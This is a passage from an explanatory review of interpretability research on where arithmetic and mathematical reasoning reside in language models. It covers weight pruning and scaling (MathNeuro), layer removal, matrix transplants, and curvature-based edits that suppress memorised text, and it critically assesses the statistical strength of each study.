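In English, removing weights improved this model's strict score. With RACE as the general task and K = 0.001%, MathNeuro selected about 16,000 weights, and setting them to zero raised the score from 73.5% to 87.7%. The flexible score rose much less, from 81.5% to 85.3%. Reading the answers, the researchers found that the pruned model had corrected some calculations, but that the improvement came mainly from following the format of the examples in the prompt. In one problem, the model found the right total of 595 both before and after pruning,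 but only the answer after pruning ended with the required phrase. The pruned model's answers were also shorter, so fewer hit the length limit. With MMLU as the general task, the strict score rose by 8.8% while the flexible score fell by 13.3%.

Small changes in a GSM8K score can therefore have little to do with mathematics. The collapse at larger K is harder to dismiss, because at every K from 1% to 15% all three models lost at least 88% of their English score under both programs. A missing phrase at the end can't explain that loss, but a model stuck in a loop before reaching an answer would fail under both programs.

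### Making the selected weights larger

If some weights support mathematics, strengthening them might improve a model's mathematical performance. Christ and colleagues multiplied the weights selected by MathNeuro by 1.1 in the four smaller models and 1.01 in Llama 8B. Accuracy on GSM8K rose by 3 to 6 percentage points, a relative gain of 4–17%, while scores on RACE and MMLU hardly changed. On the MATH dataset, factors between 1.01 and 1.05 gave relative gains of 5–35%. Scaling up random weights also helped in some models, but less consistently.

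These gains are much less certain than the losses from pruning. On a test of 200 problems, a gain of 3 to 6 points is 6 to 12 more correct answers, and the standard error of a 34% score is 3.3 points. Comparing the same problems before and after reduces this uncertainty, but all five repetitions used the same 200 problems, so their agreement doesn't show that the gain would hold on other problems.

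Christ and colleagues also searched for the best K and scaling factor. The best K varied with no obvious pattern. For Phi 1.5, it was at most 0.1% on GSM8K but 15% on MATH, as one would expect if chance often determined which K scored best. The choice of K also mattered in the full results from Shomali and colleagues, where the best gain for Llama 1B in English was 9.7% of its original score, but the average over all ten values of K and both general tasks was only about 4%, or 1.4 percentage points. In the two larger models, the English changes ranged from −1.4% to +2.4%. The researchers suspect that a factor of 1.01 was too small, or that these models already did nearly as well on GSM8K as they could.

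Shomali and colleagues conclude that when scaling helped, it mostly corrected calculation errors and left the reasoning unchanged. In one English problem, Llama 1B correctly found that three orders of pastries cost 204, 160 and 330 dollars, then gave the total as 734. After scaling, it wrote the same steps and the correct total, 694. In a Hindi problem, scaling changed the computed value of 17 / 8.50 from 1.96 to 2.

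Their other two examples fit this conclusion less well. A French problem asks how often Peter can go to the cinema with 42 dollars if each visit costs 7 dollars for the ticket and 7 for popcorn. Before scaling, the model subtracted 7 twice and answered 28. After scaling, it added the two prices and divided 42 by 14, which is a different method, not just a corrected calculation. In the German example, the scaled model gave the right answer, 80, but its steps were wrong and did not lead to that number. A program that checks only final answers would count this as an improvement.

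### How many weights, and where

In Llama 1B, with K = 15%, MathNeuro selected 1.84% of the model's weights when the general task was RACE and 1.51% when it was MMLU. More than four fifths of the top-scoring weights for mathematics were therefore also top-scoring for general language, which is why removing them without the filter does so much damage.

Christ and colleagues also checked whether the selection depends on the samples. With 100 or more samples, the weights selected from two random draws of the same datasets overlapped by roughly 95% or more. This shows that the method is reproducible, but not that the weights are specific to mathematical reasoning. Almost any such comparison between two datasets should produce a stable list, because the sizes of the weights are fixed and the average activity of each input varies less between draws as the amount of text grows.

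The weights MathNeuro selected were spread fairly evenly across the model's layers. Christ and colleagues take this as a sign that the model distributes mathematical reasoning throughout its weights. But MathNeuro picks the top K% within each layer, so every layer supplies the same share of candidates. An ability concentrated in a few layers could therefore still produce a fairly even spread. Removing whole layers is a more direct test of whether the ability is concentrated.

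To find out whether a few of the selected weights account for most of the damage, Shomali and colleagues removed random portions of them. The loss on GSM8K grew roughly in proportion to the share removed, and it mattered little which weights they removed. They conclude that the weights work collectively.

The selected weights still differ in importance. In Llama 1B, K = 0.1% selected about 254,000 weights, and removing them lowered the GSM8K score by around 81%. K = 10% selected 14.2 million weights. If the damage is proportional to the number of these weights removed, removing 254,000 of them at random would lower the score by less than 2%. The weights that pass the stricter cut are therefore far more important on average, even though no small group of them stands out.

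### The same weights in other languages

If the selected weights carry out mathematics, many of them should be the same whatever language the problem is in. To test this, Shomali and colleagues translated the datasets into German, French and Hindi with a translation model, checked about a tenth of the translations by hand, and ran MathNeuro separately in each language.

Llama 1B solved 34.0% of the GSM8K problems in English, 23.5% in German, 18.5% in French and 14.5% in Hindi. MathNeuro also selected the most weights in English and the fewest in Hindi, with German and French in between. The researchers see a connection between the two rankings, but four languages are weak evidence for it.

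Shomali and colleagues measured the overlap between two selections of weights with the Jaccard similarity, which is the number of weights in both divided by the number in at least one. For Llama 1B at K = 1%, they found a similarity of 0.38 between German and French, 0.22 between English and German, and 0.16 between English and Hindi. Random selections would give 0.005. The overlap was largest in the middle layers. At K = 10%, the similarity between German and French rose from 0.19 in the first of the 16 layers to 0.425 in the seventh, then fell to 0.20 in the last. This fits the idea that the early layers process the words of a particular language and the middle layers do processing that several languages share.

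The low figure for English and Hindi may partly result from how the measure works. If the Hindi selection were half as large as the English one and lay entirely inside it, the similarity would still be only 0.5. Shomali and colleagues mention this as one explanation for why German and Hindi overlap more (0.22) than English and Hindi. Another is that the model uses some weights mainly for languages other than English.

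The comparison with random selections also exaggerates the significance of the overlap. It assumes that the selections are independent, but the scores in every language depend partly on the same weight sizes. The translated problems contain the same numbers and calculations, so inputs that respond to digits would be active in all four languages. A stricter comparison would measure how much the mathematical selections overlap with weights selected in the same way for an unrelated task.

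## Does mathematical ability sit in particular layers or matrices?

Removing whole layers can show whether some layers matter more for mathematics than others. MathNeuro cannot show this because it selects parameters within each layer. In *Layer Importance for Mathematical Reasoning is Forged in Pre-Training*, Nepal, Shrestha and colleagues (2025) set all the attention and MLP weights of one layer to zero, tested the model, and repeated this for each layer. A layer with zero weights adds nothing to the residual stream, so the next layer receives the stream unchanged.

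The study tested four versions each of Qwen2.5-7B, which has 28 layers, and Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32: the pretrained base model, an instruction-tuned version, a version trained with RLVR, and a distilled version trained to imitate solutions written by the stronger model DeepSeek-R1. The tests were 1,000 GSM8K problems, 500 problems from the MATH dataset (MATH500), and 1,000 general-knowledge questions from TriviaQA.

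Removing most layers had fairly little effect on mathematical accuracy. The largest losses came from removing layer 23 in Qwen and layers 15 and 18 in Llama, which lowered accuracy on the two mathematical tests by 60–80%. On TriviaQA, the largest drop from removing a layer was only 10–30%. The very first layers are a separate case, because the models could not write coherent text without them.

The same layers were critical in all four versions of each model, at all five difficulty levels of MATH and in all seven subjects. Nepal and colleagues conclude that these layers become critical during pretraining and stay critical through later training. But all four versions start from the same pretrained weights, so a basic step moving to another layer would have been more surprising. Later training could also change how a model plans a solution without changing which layer it depends on for multiplication.

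### Lost calculation

The wrong answers suggest that the critical layers matter more for arithmetic than for planning a solution. In one problem, Joy reads 8 pages in 20 minutes, and the model has to work out how many hours she needs to read 120 pages. The correct answer is 5. Without layer 23, the Qwen base model still set the problem up correctly and reached 120/0.4, but it gave the result as 2,400 instead of 300 and then calculated 2,400/60 as 30. Without layer 15, Llama also set the problem up correctly, but it calculated 20/8 as 4 and 480/60 as 96.

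The same group tested this directly in a follow-up, *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning* (Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026). They gave the models 200 short problems such as (7 + 5) − 6 and looked only at the first token of the answer, so the models didn't have to write out any steps. Removing layers near the middle of Llama still caused large drops in performance, which coincided with the drops on GSM8K.

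This agrees with the circuit studies of the Llama-3 models by Cheng and colleagues and by Feucht and colleagues, which both traced the calculation to the MLP block at layer 18. When Nepal and colleagues removed the two blocks of layer 18 separately, removing the MLP block did about as much damage as removing the whole layer, and removing the attention block did almost none. At layer 15, both blocks contributed. Three quite different methods suggest that layer 18 is a place where Llama calculates.

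There is less evidence about what Qwen's layer 23 does, but its role is not purely mathematical. Shrestha and colleagues found that removing it also made the model leave parentheses unbalanced when writing code. Removing single layers mostly did not affect summaries of news articles, so the critical layers seem to matter for tasks that need exact results rather than for long answers in general.

How researchers score a test also affects which layers look important. In *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning*, Song, Wang and colleagues (2025) removed layers from Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B and scored the same MMLU questions in different ways. When they compared the probabilities of the given options, only the earliest layers mattered much. When the model had to write its answer, removing middle and late layers also caused large drops. On MathQA, which they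 scored by probabilities, the largest drops in Llama were only 6 to 8 percentage points, perhaps because a model can recognise a plausible answer without being able to calculate it.

On GSM8K, where models write out their solutions, Song and colleagues also found sharp drops at a few layers. In Qwen3-8B, these included layers 6, 23 and 35, and the worst losses exceeded 50 points. This supports the general finding of Nepal and colleagues in a newer model. The two studies differ slightly on distillation, since Song and colleagues found the distilled Llama a little less sensitive than the original to the removal of late layers.

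### Damage to later layers

Removing a layer also changes the input of every layer after it. Let $x_k$ be the stream that enters layer k and $f_k(x_k)$ what the layer adds. If researchers remove layer j, and $x'_k$ is the altered stream that later layers receive, the stream at the end of the model changes by

$$\Delta=-f_j(x_j)+\sum_{k>j}\big[f_k(x'_k)-f_k(x_k)\big]$$

The first term is the missing contribution of layer j, and the sum is the change in what all later layers add. For example, suppose the stream is a single number, 4, one layer adds 1, and the next adds the square of what it receives. The result is 5 + 25 = 30. Without the first layer, it is 4 + 16 = 20. Of the drop of 10, only 1 is the first layer's own contribution, and the other 9 is the change in what the second layer adds.

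An accuracy score can't separate the two terms. But damage to later layers is unlikely to explain the whole pattern. If it did, early layers would generally matter most, because they have the most layers after them. Shrestha and colleagues found that they could remove several early layers of Qwen with little effect, but not layer 23, near the end. The small losses on TriviaQA are also evidence against a general breakdown.

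Further training shows roughly how much of the damage can be repaired. Shrestha and colleagues removed a quarter of the layers from Qwen and retrained all the remaining weights on GSM8K solutions written by the original model. Accuracy fell from 89.4% to 2.1% when the layers were removed and recovered to 65.2% after retraining. In Llama, it fell from 79.3% to 0.9% and recovered to 51.5%. The remaining layers may have adjusted to their new inputs or learned some of the missing computation, but we can't tell which from the scores.

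Researchers have also removed much smaller parts, with even larger effects that are harder to interpret. In Qwen3-8B, Song and colleagues found single attention heads in layer 35, the last layer, whose removal lowered GSM8K accuracy by about 60 points. *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models* (2026) reports that removing one selected head lowered GSM8K accuracy from 68.8% to 1.4% in a 7-billion-parameter model. But of three early heads chosen at random, one also lowered accuracy by 45.4 points when removed, and the researchers draw no conclusion about what the selected head does. They did not check whether the model had lost its ability to reason or only its ability to write a usable answer.

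*Less is MoE* (2026) gives an example of the second kind of failure. Removing about 12 of the 1.35 million MLP neurons in Qwen1.5-MoE reduced its GSM8K accuracy from 35.9% to 0.8%. The share of answers with any real reasoning fell from 60.0% to 4.2%, and some answers were garbled copies of the question with the names changed. These neurons are necessary for solving word problems, but probably for much else as well.

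### Evenly spread weights and indispensable layers

A few layers can be critical even though the weights MathNeuro selects are spread evenly across all layers, because MathNeuro and layer removal measure different things. Digits and symbols can raise MathNeuro's scores in every layer, whereas removing a layer tests whether the rest of the model can work without it.

Suppose five layers each contain 1,000 selected weights. Four do overlapping work, and only the fifth combines the two numbers being added. Removing one of the four has little effect because the other three still do the work, but removing the fifth makes addition impossible. Counting selected weights would not reveal this difference. The essential part of a layer can also be very small, like the 28 addition neurons that Feucht and colleagues found in layer 18 of Llama.

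### Transplanting the output projection

Other researchers have asked which type of matrix matters, across all layers. *Who Reasons in the Large Language Models?* (Shao and Wu, 2025) argues that it is attention's output matrix, $W_O$, also called the output projection. Shao and Wu noticed that $W_O$ changed more than most other matrices when a model learned to reason from worked solutions, and they tested its importance with transplants.

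The recipient was Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, and the donor was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a stronger reasoning model made from it by further training. The two have the same architecture, so a matrix from one fits into the other. Shao and Wu replaced one type of matrix in every layer of the recipient with the donor's version, left everything else alone, and did no further training. They then tested the hybrids on the 30 problems of AIME 2024:

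| Model | Accuracy | Problems solved | Average tokens written |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recipient, unchanged | 0.067 | 2 | 2,421 |
| With the donor's output projection | 0.200 | 6 | 5,418 |
| With the donor's query, key and value matrices | 0.000 | 0 | 2,058 |
| With the donor's MLP matrices | 0.000 | 0 | 15,532 |
| Donor | 0.233 | 7 | 11,892 |

It is surprising that any such hybrid works, and the one with the donor's output projection nearly matched the donor. But it solved only four more problems than the recipient. Even if it solved both of the recipient's problems and four new ones, all four differences would favor the same model one time in eight by chance. The fall from two problems to none is even weaker evidence.

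The zeros also don't show that the other matrices are unimportant for reasoning. With the donor's MLP matrices, the model wrote strings of repeated words about walking speeds. The donor's MLP blocks had adapted to the donor's attention blocks during training, so the transplant may have failed because they don't work with the recipient's attention blocks.

A successful transplant is also ambiguous. It shows that the changes in one matrix are enough to transfer a behaviour into a model that already has everything else. The recipient here was a specialised mathematics model, and its answers became more than twice as long with the new output projection. The transplant may have made the model work through problems at length, using mathematical ability it already had. The results at 7 billion parameters fit this explanation, because the transplant still lengthened answers there but did not notably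 improve accuracy. Shao and Wu suspect that differences in the models' normalisation weights, which rescale the stream before each block, interfered, but transplanting those weights too did not help.

### Training or deleting one type of matrix

For larger models, Shao and Wu switched to training only some of the weights. They trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 1,000 worked solutions. When they trained only the embedding, unembedding and normalisation weights, the model solved 6 of 30 problems on AIME 2024 and 75.6% of MATH500. When they also trained the output projection, it solved 11 of 30 and 89.0%. Training all the weights gave 11 of 30 and 90.6%. The 14-billion-parameter version showed a similar pattern.

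This is better evidence than the transplants, because MATH500 has many more problems and the rest of the model stays compatible. It shows that training the output projection together with those other weights is enough for most of the gain. But Shao and Wu did not train the MLP matrices or the query matrix in place of the output projection, so another type of matrix might have worked just as well.

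They also set matrices to zero in layers 5 to 30 of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model to see which ones it needs for conversation. The model still gave sensible replies without its output projections ($W_O$), and they took this as a sign that these matrices serve reasoning instead. But it also gave sensible replies without its value matrices ($W_V$). The two deletions have the same effect, because everything a head writes passes through both matrices, and if either is zero, the head adds nothing. Only the product $W_O W_V$ affects the output, so doubling one matrix and halving the other gives the same model. It is therefore partly arbitrary to credit an ability to one of them. The test also graded only replies in conversation and did not measure how the deletions affected the model's mathematics.

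### Other answers

*When Reasoning Meets Compression* (Zhang, Kwek and colleagues, 2025) used a different method and identified a different matrix. It estimated how strongly each matrix in distilled DeepSeek-R1 models affects behaviours such as backtracking and testing examples. The up matrix of the MLP block in the last layer had one of the strongest estimated effects. Storing only this matrix at lower precision, with 3 bits per weight, reduced average accuracy by 16.3% on tests of mathematics, logic and reasoning about time. The last layer writes directly to the final scores, and no later layer can correct its errors, so this result too may reflect how the model produces answers more than how it reasons.

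Song and colleagues swapped output projections between Llama-3.1-8B and its distilled version, one layer at a time. Putting the distilled model's matrix into the original slightly raised its GSM8K score in some middle layers. The reverse swap lowered the distilled model's score by up to 6 points, mostly in early and middle layers. The output projections therefore contain some of what distillation added, but no single layer's projection contains much of it.

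Transplanting whole layers avoids some of the compatibility problems, because the attention and MLP blocks in a layer stay together. *Layer Swapping for Zero-Shot Cross-Lingual Transfer in Large Language Models* (2024) used an early version of the method to combine the middle layers of a model trained on English mathematics with the outer layers of one trained on another language. In *Rethinking the Multilingual Reasoning Gap with Layer Swap*, Lasbordes, Chatelain and Seddah (2026) applied the method to models that write long solutions. They trained copies of Qwen3-8B to reason in six languages, then moved a block of middle layers from the English copy into the others.

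After the swap, the French model's accuracy on AIME 2024 and 2025 rose from 55.7% to 59.1%, and it still reasoned in French. The German, Spanish, Chinese and Swahili models improved by 1 to 4 points. These gains are smaller than the one Shao and Wu reported but more reliable, because each score averages 30 runs. They fit Shomali and colleagues' finding that the weights selected for mathematics in different languages overlap most in the middle layers. But both original models could already reason, so the swap shows only that the English copy's middle layers were somewhat better and that they work in other languages.

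Researchers can test whether a part is necessary as well as sufficient by combining a transplant with the opposite experiment, training everything except that part. *What does RL improve for Visual Reasoning?* (2026) did this for models that answer questions about images. Transplants linked the gains from reinforcement learning to the middle and late layers, and freezing the late layers during training eliminated the gains. Shao and Wu did not run the matching test, training every matrix except the output projection.

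## Does arithmetic depend on the same kind of weights as memorised text?

Some parts of a weight matrix affect almost every prediction a model makes, while others matter only for a few memorised passages. In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) removed the rarely used parts of a few matrices to stop a model from reciting its training data. The edited model scored about a third lower on mathematics tests but solved logic problems about as well as before.

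### Loss curvature

Training reduces the loss, a number that measures how badly a model predicts the next token. In a trained model, moving the weights a small distance δ in some direction changes the average loss by about

$$\Delta L\approx\tfrac12\,h\,\delta^2$$

where h is the curvature of the loss in that direction. If h = 12, moving the weights by 0.1 raises the loss by 0.06. If h = 1, the same move raises it by only 0.005. Researchers call directions with high curvature sharp and those with low curvature flat. A single direction can involve many weights, for example by raising some and lowering others.

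The Hessian, a table of second derivatives with one entry for each pair of weights, gives the exact curvature in every direction. A matrix with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, so its Hessian has a trillion entries. Merullo and colleagues therefore used an approximation called K-FAC (Kronecker-factored approximate curvature), which James Martens and Roger Grosse introduced in 2015 to speed up training. For the same matrix, K-FAC needs only two tables with a million entries each.

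### How K-FAC estimates curvature

Let a be the input vector of a weight matrix W, and let g be the gradient at its output, a list of numbers that gives how fast the loss would change if each entry of the output increased. Now add a small rank-one piece to W that reads the direction v and writes the direction u, with size δ. The output changes by δ(v·a)u, so the loss on this token changes by about

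$$\delta\,(u\cdot g)\,(v\cdot a)$$

The change in loss is large only if the input has a large component along v and the loss is sensitive to the output along u. The change is positive for some tokens and negative for others, so researchers square it before averaging. With δ = 1, the average square is the Fisher information in this direction. It equals the average curvature if the target tokens are drawn from the model's own predicted probabilities, which is how Merullo and colleagues chose them.

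K-FAC then treats the two factors as independent, so that the average of their product becomes a product of two averages:

$$h(u,v)=\mathbb E\big[(u\cdot g)^2(v\cdot a)^2\big]\approx \mathbb E\big[(u\cdot g)^2\big]\;\mathbb E\big[(v\cdot a)^2\big]=(u^{\top}Gu)\,(v^{\top}Av)$$

Here $A=\mathbb E[aa^{\top}]$ is the covariance matrix of the input activations and $G=\mathbb E[gg^{\top}]$ is the covariance matrix of the output gradients, both without the mean subtracted. The eigenvectors of each matrix are directions at right angles to each other. Each eigenvector of A has an eigenvalue μ, the average squared size of the inputs along that direction. Each eigenvector of G has an eigenvalue λ, the average squared size of the gradients along that direction, which measures how sensitive the loss is to the output there. If u and v are eigenvectors, the estimated curvature is λμ.

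### Why memorised text lies in flat directions

Earlier research had linked memorisation to high curvature. In *Memorization Through the Lens of Curvature of Loss Function Around Samples* (2024), Garg, Ravikumar and Roy measured how sharply an image classifier's loss curves around each training image and found that this curvature tracks how far the network has memorised the image. They varied the image, not the weights, but the intuition in both cases is that exact recall is brittle, so a small change can sharply raise the loss on that item.

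Merullo and colleagues averaged the curvature over many texts, which reverses the relationship. Suppose a model has memorised one passage in a sample of 1,000 texts. The direction it uses for this passage has a curvature of 100 on that text and 0 on the other 999, so its average is 0.1. Another direction helps with grammar and has a curvature of 5 on every text, so its average is also 5. The direction for the memorised passage is 50 times flatter on average, even though it is 20 times sharper on the passage itself. Other memorised passages use different directions, so they don't raise this average.

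The model's activations fit this explanation. Merullo and colleagues compared memorised text with ordinary text in the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo-2 7B, whose training data are public. At the input of the MLP block in layer 22, the flattest half of the directions responded 23.1% more strongly to memorised text, and the sharpest tenth responded 26% more strongly to ordinary text. Singular value decomposition, which uses only the weights, separated the two kinds of text less consistently.

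### Removing the flat directions

The edit starts by rewriting W in terms of the two sets of eigenvectors. Each pair of an output direction $u_i$ and an input direction $v_j$ gets a coefficient $C_{ij}=u_i^{\top}Wv_j$, which is the amount of that rank-one piece in the matrix. The researchers rank the pairs by $\lambda_i\mu_j$ and keep the highest ones until their products add up to a set share of the total. They set the other coefficients to zero and convert the result back into an ordinary weight matrix:

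$$W_{\text{edited}}=\sum_{(i,j)\ \text{kept}} C_{ij}\,u_i v_j^{\top}$$

For a matrix with two inputs and two outputs, let λ = (4, 1) and μ = (3, 1), with made-up coefficients:

| Pair | λμ | Running share of the total | Coefficient before | Coefficient after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $u_1, v_1$ | 12 | 60% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| $u_1, v_2$ | 4 | 80% | −2 | −2 |
| $u_2, v_1$ | 3 | 95% | 3 | 0 |
| $u_2, v_2$ | 1 | 100% | 1 | 0 |

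The products add up to 20, so keeping 80% of the total retains the first two pairs. Keeping 60% would retain only the first.

In OLMo-2 7B, which has 32 layers, Merullo and colleagues kept 60% of the total curvature in the gate and up matrices of layers 23, 24 and 25. They estimated the curvature from about 20 million tokens of training data, which requires no examples of memorised text. They did use such examples to choose the layers and the 60% threshold after trying many combinations, but they did not choose these settings for their effect on arithmetic.

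### Effects on recitation

To test recitation, the researchers gave the model the first 64 tokens of passages it had memorised from its training data and checked whether it wrote the next 48 exactly. It did so 99.9% of the time before the edit and 3.4% afterwards. On a separate set of famous quotations, where it had to supply the last eight tokens, its success rate fell from 99.9% to 16.1%. The edit also did some general damage, raising perplexity (a measure of prediction error) on ordinary text from 19.0 to 22.8.

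They compared the curvature edit with BalancedSubnet, an earlier method that learns which individual MLP weights to switch off so that a model fails to recite a given list of memorised passages. BalancedSubnet worked almost as well as the curvature edit on passages from the same source as that list, but the model still completed 60% of the quotations. Truncating singular values in one layer suppressed recitation about as well as the curvature edit.

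An experiment with an image classifier gives cleaner evidence that flat directions hold memorised material. Merullo and colleagues trained the classifier with random labels on 10% of the images, labels it could only memorise. After a similar edit to remove flat directions, it gave the random label for 3.5% of these images, down from 81.6%, and the true label for 66.5%, up from 10.5%. Its accuracy on new images rose from 67.0% to 71.7%.

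### Effects on arithmetic and logic

The language model's scores on other tasks fell by very different amounts:

| Kind of task | Share of the original score kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Questions with the source text supplied (open-book) | 93–99% |
| Factual questions from memory (closed-book) | 74–86% |
| Mathematics | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorised text | 3–16% |

These ranges cover a selection of benchmarks, and some other tasks that involve calculation suffered more. The individual scores also allow a comparison with BalancedSubnet:

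| Test | Original | Curvature edit | BalancedSubnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 67.5% | 44.7% | 61.0% |
| MMLU-Pro, mathematics | 23.4% | 15.8% | 22.6% |
| MMLU-Pro, computer science | 26.1% | 26.3% | 25.1% |
| Multi-step arithmetic | 29.2% | 11.6% | 27.2% |
| Counting objects | 62.4% | 39.6% | 45.6% |
| Boolean expressions | 76.4% | 81.2% | 75.6% |
| Ordering three objects from clues | 56.4% | 60.8% | 56.8% |

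MMLU-Pro is a harder version of MMLU with up to ten options per question, so a model can get about 10% by guessing. OLMo's mathematics score above that level fell by more than half, while its computer science score did not fall. The last four tests in the table belong to BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of 27 reasoning tasks. The three largest losses in that collection were in counting objects, multi-step arithmetic, and deciding whether a series of steps leads back to the starting point, all of which require adding or counting.

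BalancedSubnet raised perplexity slightly more than the curvature edit did, to 23.6, but lowered the GSM8K score by only 6.5 points, so general damage to the model is unlikely to explain why the curvature edit hurt arithmetic. The result also shows that a model can stop reciting certain passages without losing much arithmetic. But after BalancedSubnet, the model often wrote "measure measure measure" when it reached a memorised passage, so the method may have blocked the output without removing what the model had stored.

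On one GSM8K problem, the edited model went wrong only in the final addition. Seattle has 20 sheep, Charleston has four times as many, and Toulouse has twice as many as Charleston. Both the original and edited models correctly found 80 sheep for Charleston and 160 for Toulouse, and both wrote the final sum as 20 + 80 + 160. The original model answered 260 and the edited one 220. Not every pair of answers matched this closely, but *Understanding Memorization via Loss Curvature*, Goodfire's own explanation of the study, attributes most of the loss on mathematics tests to such calculation errors. In Llama and Qwen, Cheng and colleagues had measured the same split between setting up a problem and calculating the answer.

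The evidence that logical reasoning improved is much weaker. The gain on Boolean expressions is 12 more correct answers out of 250, which could be chance. Merullo and colleagues also give an example of improved reasoning, in which the model evaluates "False or not (True) and False". The original model answered True, and the edited model correctly answered False. But the edited model's steps contain two errors. It applied "or" before "and", against the rule it had just written down, and it evaluated "False or not (True)" as True. The second error didn't change the answer because the wrong order left "and False" as the last step, which makes any result False. It is safer to conclude that the edit left logical reasoning mostly intact.

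### Memorised sums or rarely used machinery

Merullo and colleagues offer two explanations for the loss of arithmetic. A model of this size may have memorised many sums, much as it memorises quotations. Or it may calculate them with a precise mechanism that uses directions rarely needed for other text.

Average curvature can't distinguish a general skill that is rarely used from a single memorised passage. Suppose a direction is essential for all addition and has a curvature of 100 whenever the model has to add, but only one text in 1,000 contains a sum. Its average curvature is 0.1, the same as for the memorised passage in the earlier example, so the edit would remove both directions.

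Before editing, the researchers measured how strongly different tasks activate the flat directions in layers 23 to 25. Two-digit addition and subtraction activated them relatively strongly, as memorised text does, while open-book questions activated them much less. These differences roughly matched how much performance each task lost after the edit. This supports the claim that arithmetic uses the removed directions, but a rarely used mechanism for addition would produce the same pattern.

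Memorisation is plausible because a model with 7 billion parameters could store all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. *Even GPT-5.2 Can't Count to Five* (2026) found signs of memorisation in multiplication by Qwen2.5. The range each model could handle before its first mistake hardly grew between 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, rose slightly at 14 billion, and then grew steadily at 32 and 72 billion. The researchers attribute answers for numbers from about 15 to 25 largely to incomplete memorisation. Larger models' errors followed clearer patterns and depended more on carries, as expected if those models had learned rules. OLMo-2 7B is in the size range where Qwen seemed to memorise, but it belongs to a different model family, and the operation here is addition rather than multiplication.

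The best evidence for the second explanation comes from Llama-3.1-8B, in which Feucht and colleagues found 28 neurons that add numbers in both ordinary sums and calendar questions. A mechanism that works across such different questions is not a list of memorised sums. But nobody has shown that OLMo has similar neurons or that such neurons depend on flat directions. Merullo and colleagues say that their results don't rule out a precise structure like the helix. Many narrow heuristics could also lie in flat directions, since each would be useful for only some sums.

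After the edit, accuracy on common kinds of fact, such as a country's largest city, changed by a few points, but on the least common kinds, such as who runs a company, it fell by as much as 78% of its original value. A similar comparison between common and rare sums could test whether OLMo memorised its arithmetic. If it did, the edit should damage rare sums more. If it has a general adding mechanism, the damage should depend more on a sum's difficulty than on how often the sum appears in the training data. Merullo and colleagues did not make this comparison.

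Alternatively, the edited model might still compute 260 but fail to convert it into the right token. In GPT-J, middle layers produce the sum and later ones turn it into scores for the answers. If OLMo is organised the same way, the edited layers, 23 to 25 of 32, would fall in the later stage. Patching activations before and after the edited layers could test this.

### Problems with the approximation and the ranking

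K-FAC makes two simplifications. It ignores how weights in different layers interact, and it treats a layer's input activations and output gradients as independent (*AI Engram*, 2026). *Steering by Influence* (2026) notes that in practice the activations and gradients are dependent. Merullo and colleagues add that the estimates for the flattest directions may be numerically unreliable, although they don't expect this to affect the edit.

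The ranking is also questionable because λμ doesn't include how much of each piece the matrix contains. By the formula for small changes, setting a coefficient C to zero raises the loss by about ½λμC². In the two-by-two example, removing the third pair would raise the loss by about ½ × 3 × 3² = 13.5, and removing the first would raise it by only 1.5, yet the edit keeps the first and removes the third. *K-FAC Memorization Suppression*, an independent attempt to reproduce the edit on the 1-billion-parameter OLMo-2, proposes ranking pairs by λμC² instead. This might preserve some of the model's arithmetic ability, though the formula becomes unreliable when the change is large, as it is here.

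The same issue arises for methods that assume a model can be changed safely along flat directions. *CrispEdit* (2026) confines edits to low-curvature directions to preserve a model's existing abilities, and *CurvDelta* (2026) uses these directions to teach new skills, including mathematical reasoning. This doesn't contradict the results on OLMo, since adding a small change along a direction differs from deleting the matrix's entire component along it. But low curvature shows only that a direction matters little for the texts in the sample. If the sample contained no arithmetic, an edit along a low-curvature direction could still damage the model's arithmetic.

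### Tests in other networks

Bernstein, Goddard and colleagues (2026), in *Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks*, checked the main idea on small networks, calculating each layer's Fisher information exactly instead of using K-FAC. They trained an image classifier on ordinary photographs and 500 images of random noise with random labels. When they kept only the sharpest 45 or so directions in the first layer, the network recognised photographs almost as well as before but gave the memorised label for less than 30% of the noise images. They found no such separation in the last layer.

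The separation also depended on which data Merullo and colleagues used to estimate the curvature. They had trained another network on photographs, 10% of which they had deliberately mislabelled. When they estimated the curvature from correctly labelled images only, the sharp directions across the whole network favoured the real task. When they included the mislabelled images, this advantage remained only in some individual layers. For OLMo, they used a general mixture of training data, so their ranking reflects how much each direction matters in that mixture. The directions used in arithmetic might not look flat if the sample consisted of sums.

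Bernstein and colleagues also tested the explanation for why memorised items look flat by measuring how much each image contributes to the curvature in each direction. With the noise images, photographs dominated the sharp directions and noise dominated the flat ones, as expected. But with the mislabelled photographs, both groups contributed in the same proportion in every direction, so averaging over many examples doesn't fully explain the separation in that network.

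Their third experiment used a small transformer that had to work out a linear rule from examples in its prompt. Early in training it could handle new rules, but it later memorised the rules in its training data and got worse at new ones. Removing flat directions from the MLP block in its second layer recovered about half of the lost performance on new rules. Doing the same in the attention block made the model worse.

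They also derived when removing flat directions harms a simple linear model. If a useful feature varies too little across the data, its direction becomes mixed with those that fit noise, and removing the flat directions removes the feature too. This shows that a general ability can end up among the flat directions without being memorised, as the second explanation for OLMo's arithmetic requires. But none of these networks did arithmetic with written numbers, and Bernstein and colleagues warn that the pattern may change in larger models.

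Merullo and colleagues tested recitation in two sizes of language model but arithmetic in only one. In the smaller model, the 1-billion-parameter OLMo-2, the edit reduced exact recitation of training passages from 98.5% to 2.8% and of quotations from 98.5% to 27.7%, but they did not test the model on mathematics or logic. When Shrestha and colleagues removed layers from Qwen and Llama, the models also got worse at elementary sums. However, removing a layer deletes both sharp and flat directions, so this result can't show which of them the sums depend on. Goodfire suggests training an edited model to do arithmetic again, and lists as an open question how the edit would affect advanced mathematics in more capable models.

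## Which weights change when a model is trained to reason?

RLVR seems to leave most of a model's weights unchanged, even though it can adjust all of them and can greatly improve the model's mathematics. Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, compared published models before and after reinforcement learning and found that 68.5% to 96.0% of the weights had not changed, depending on the model. After SFT, only 6–15% were unchanged.

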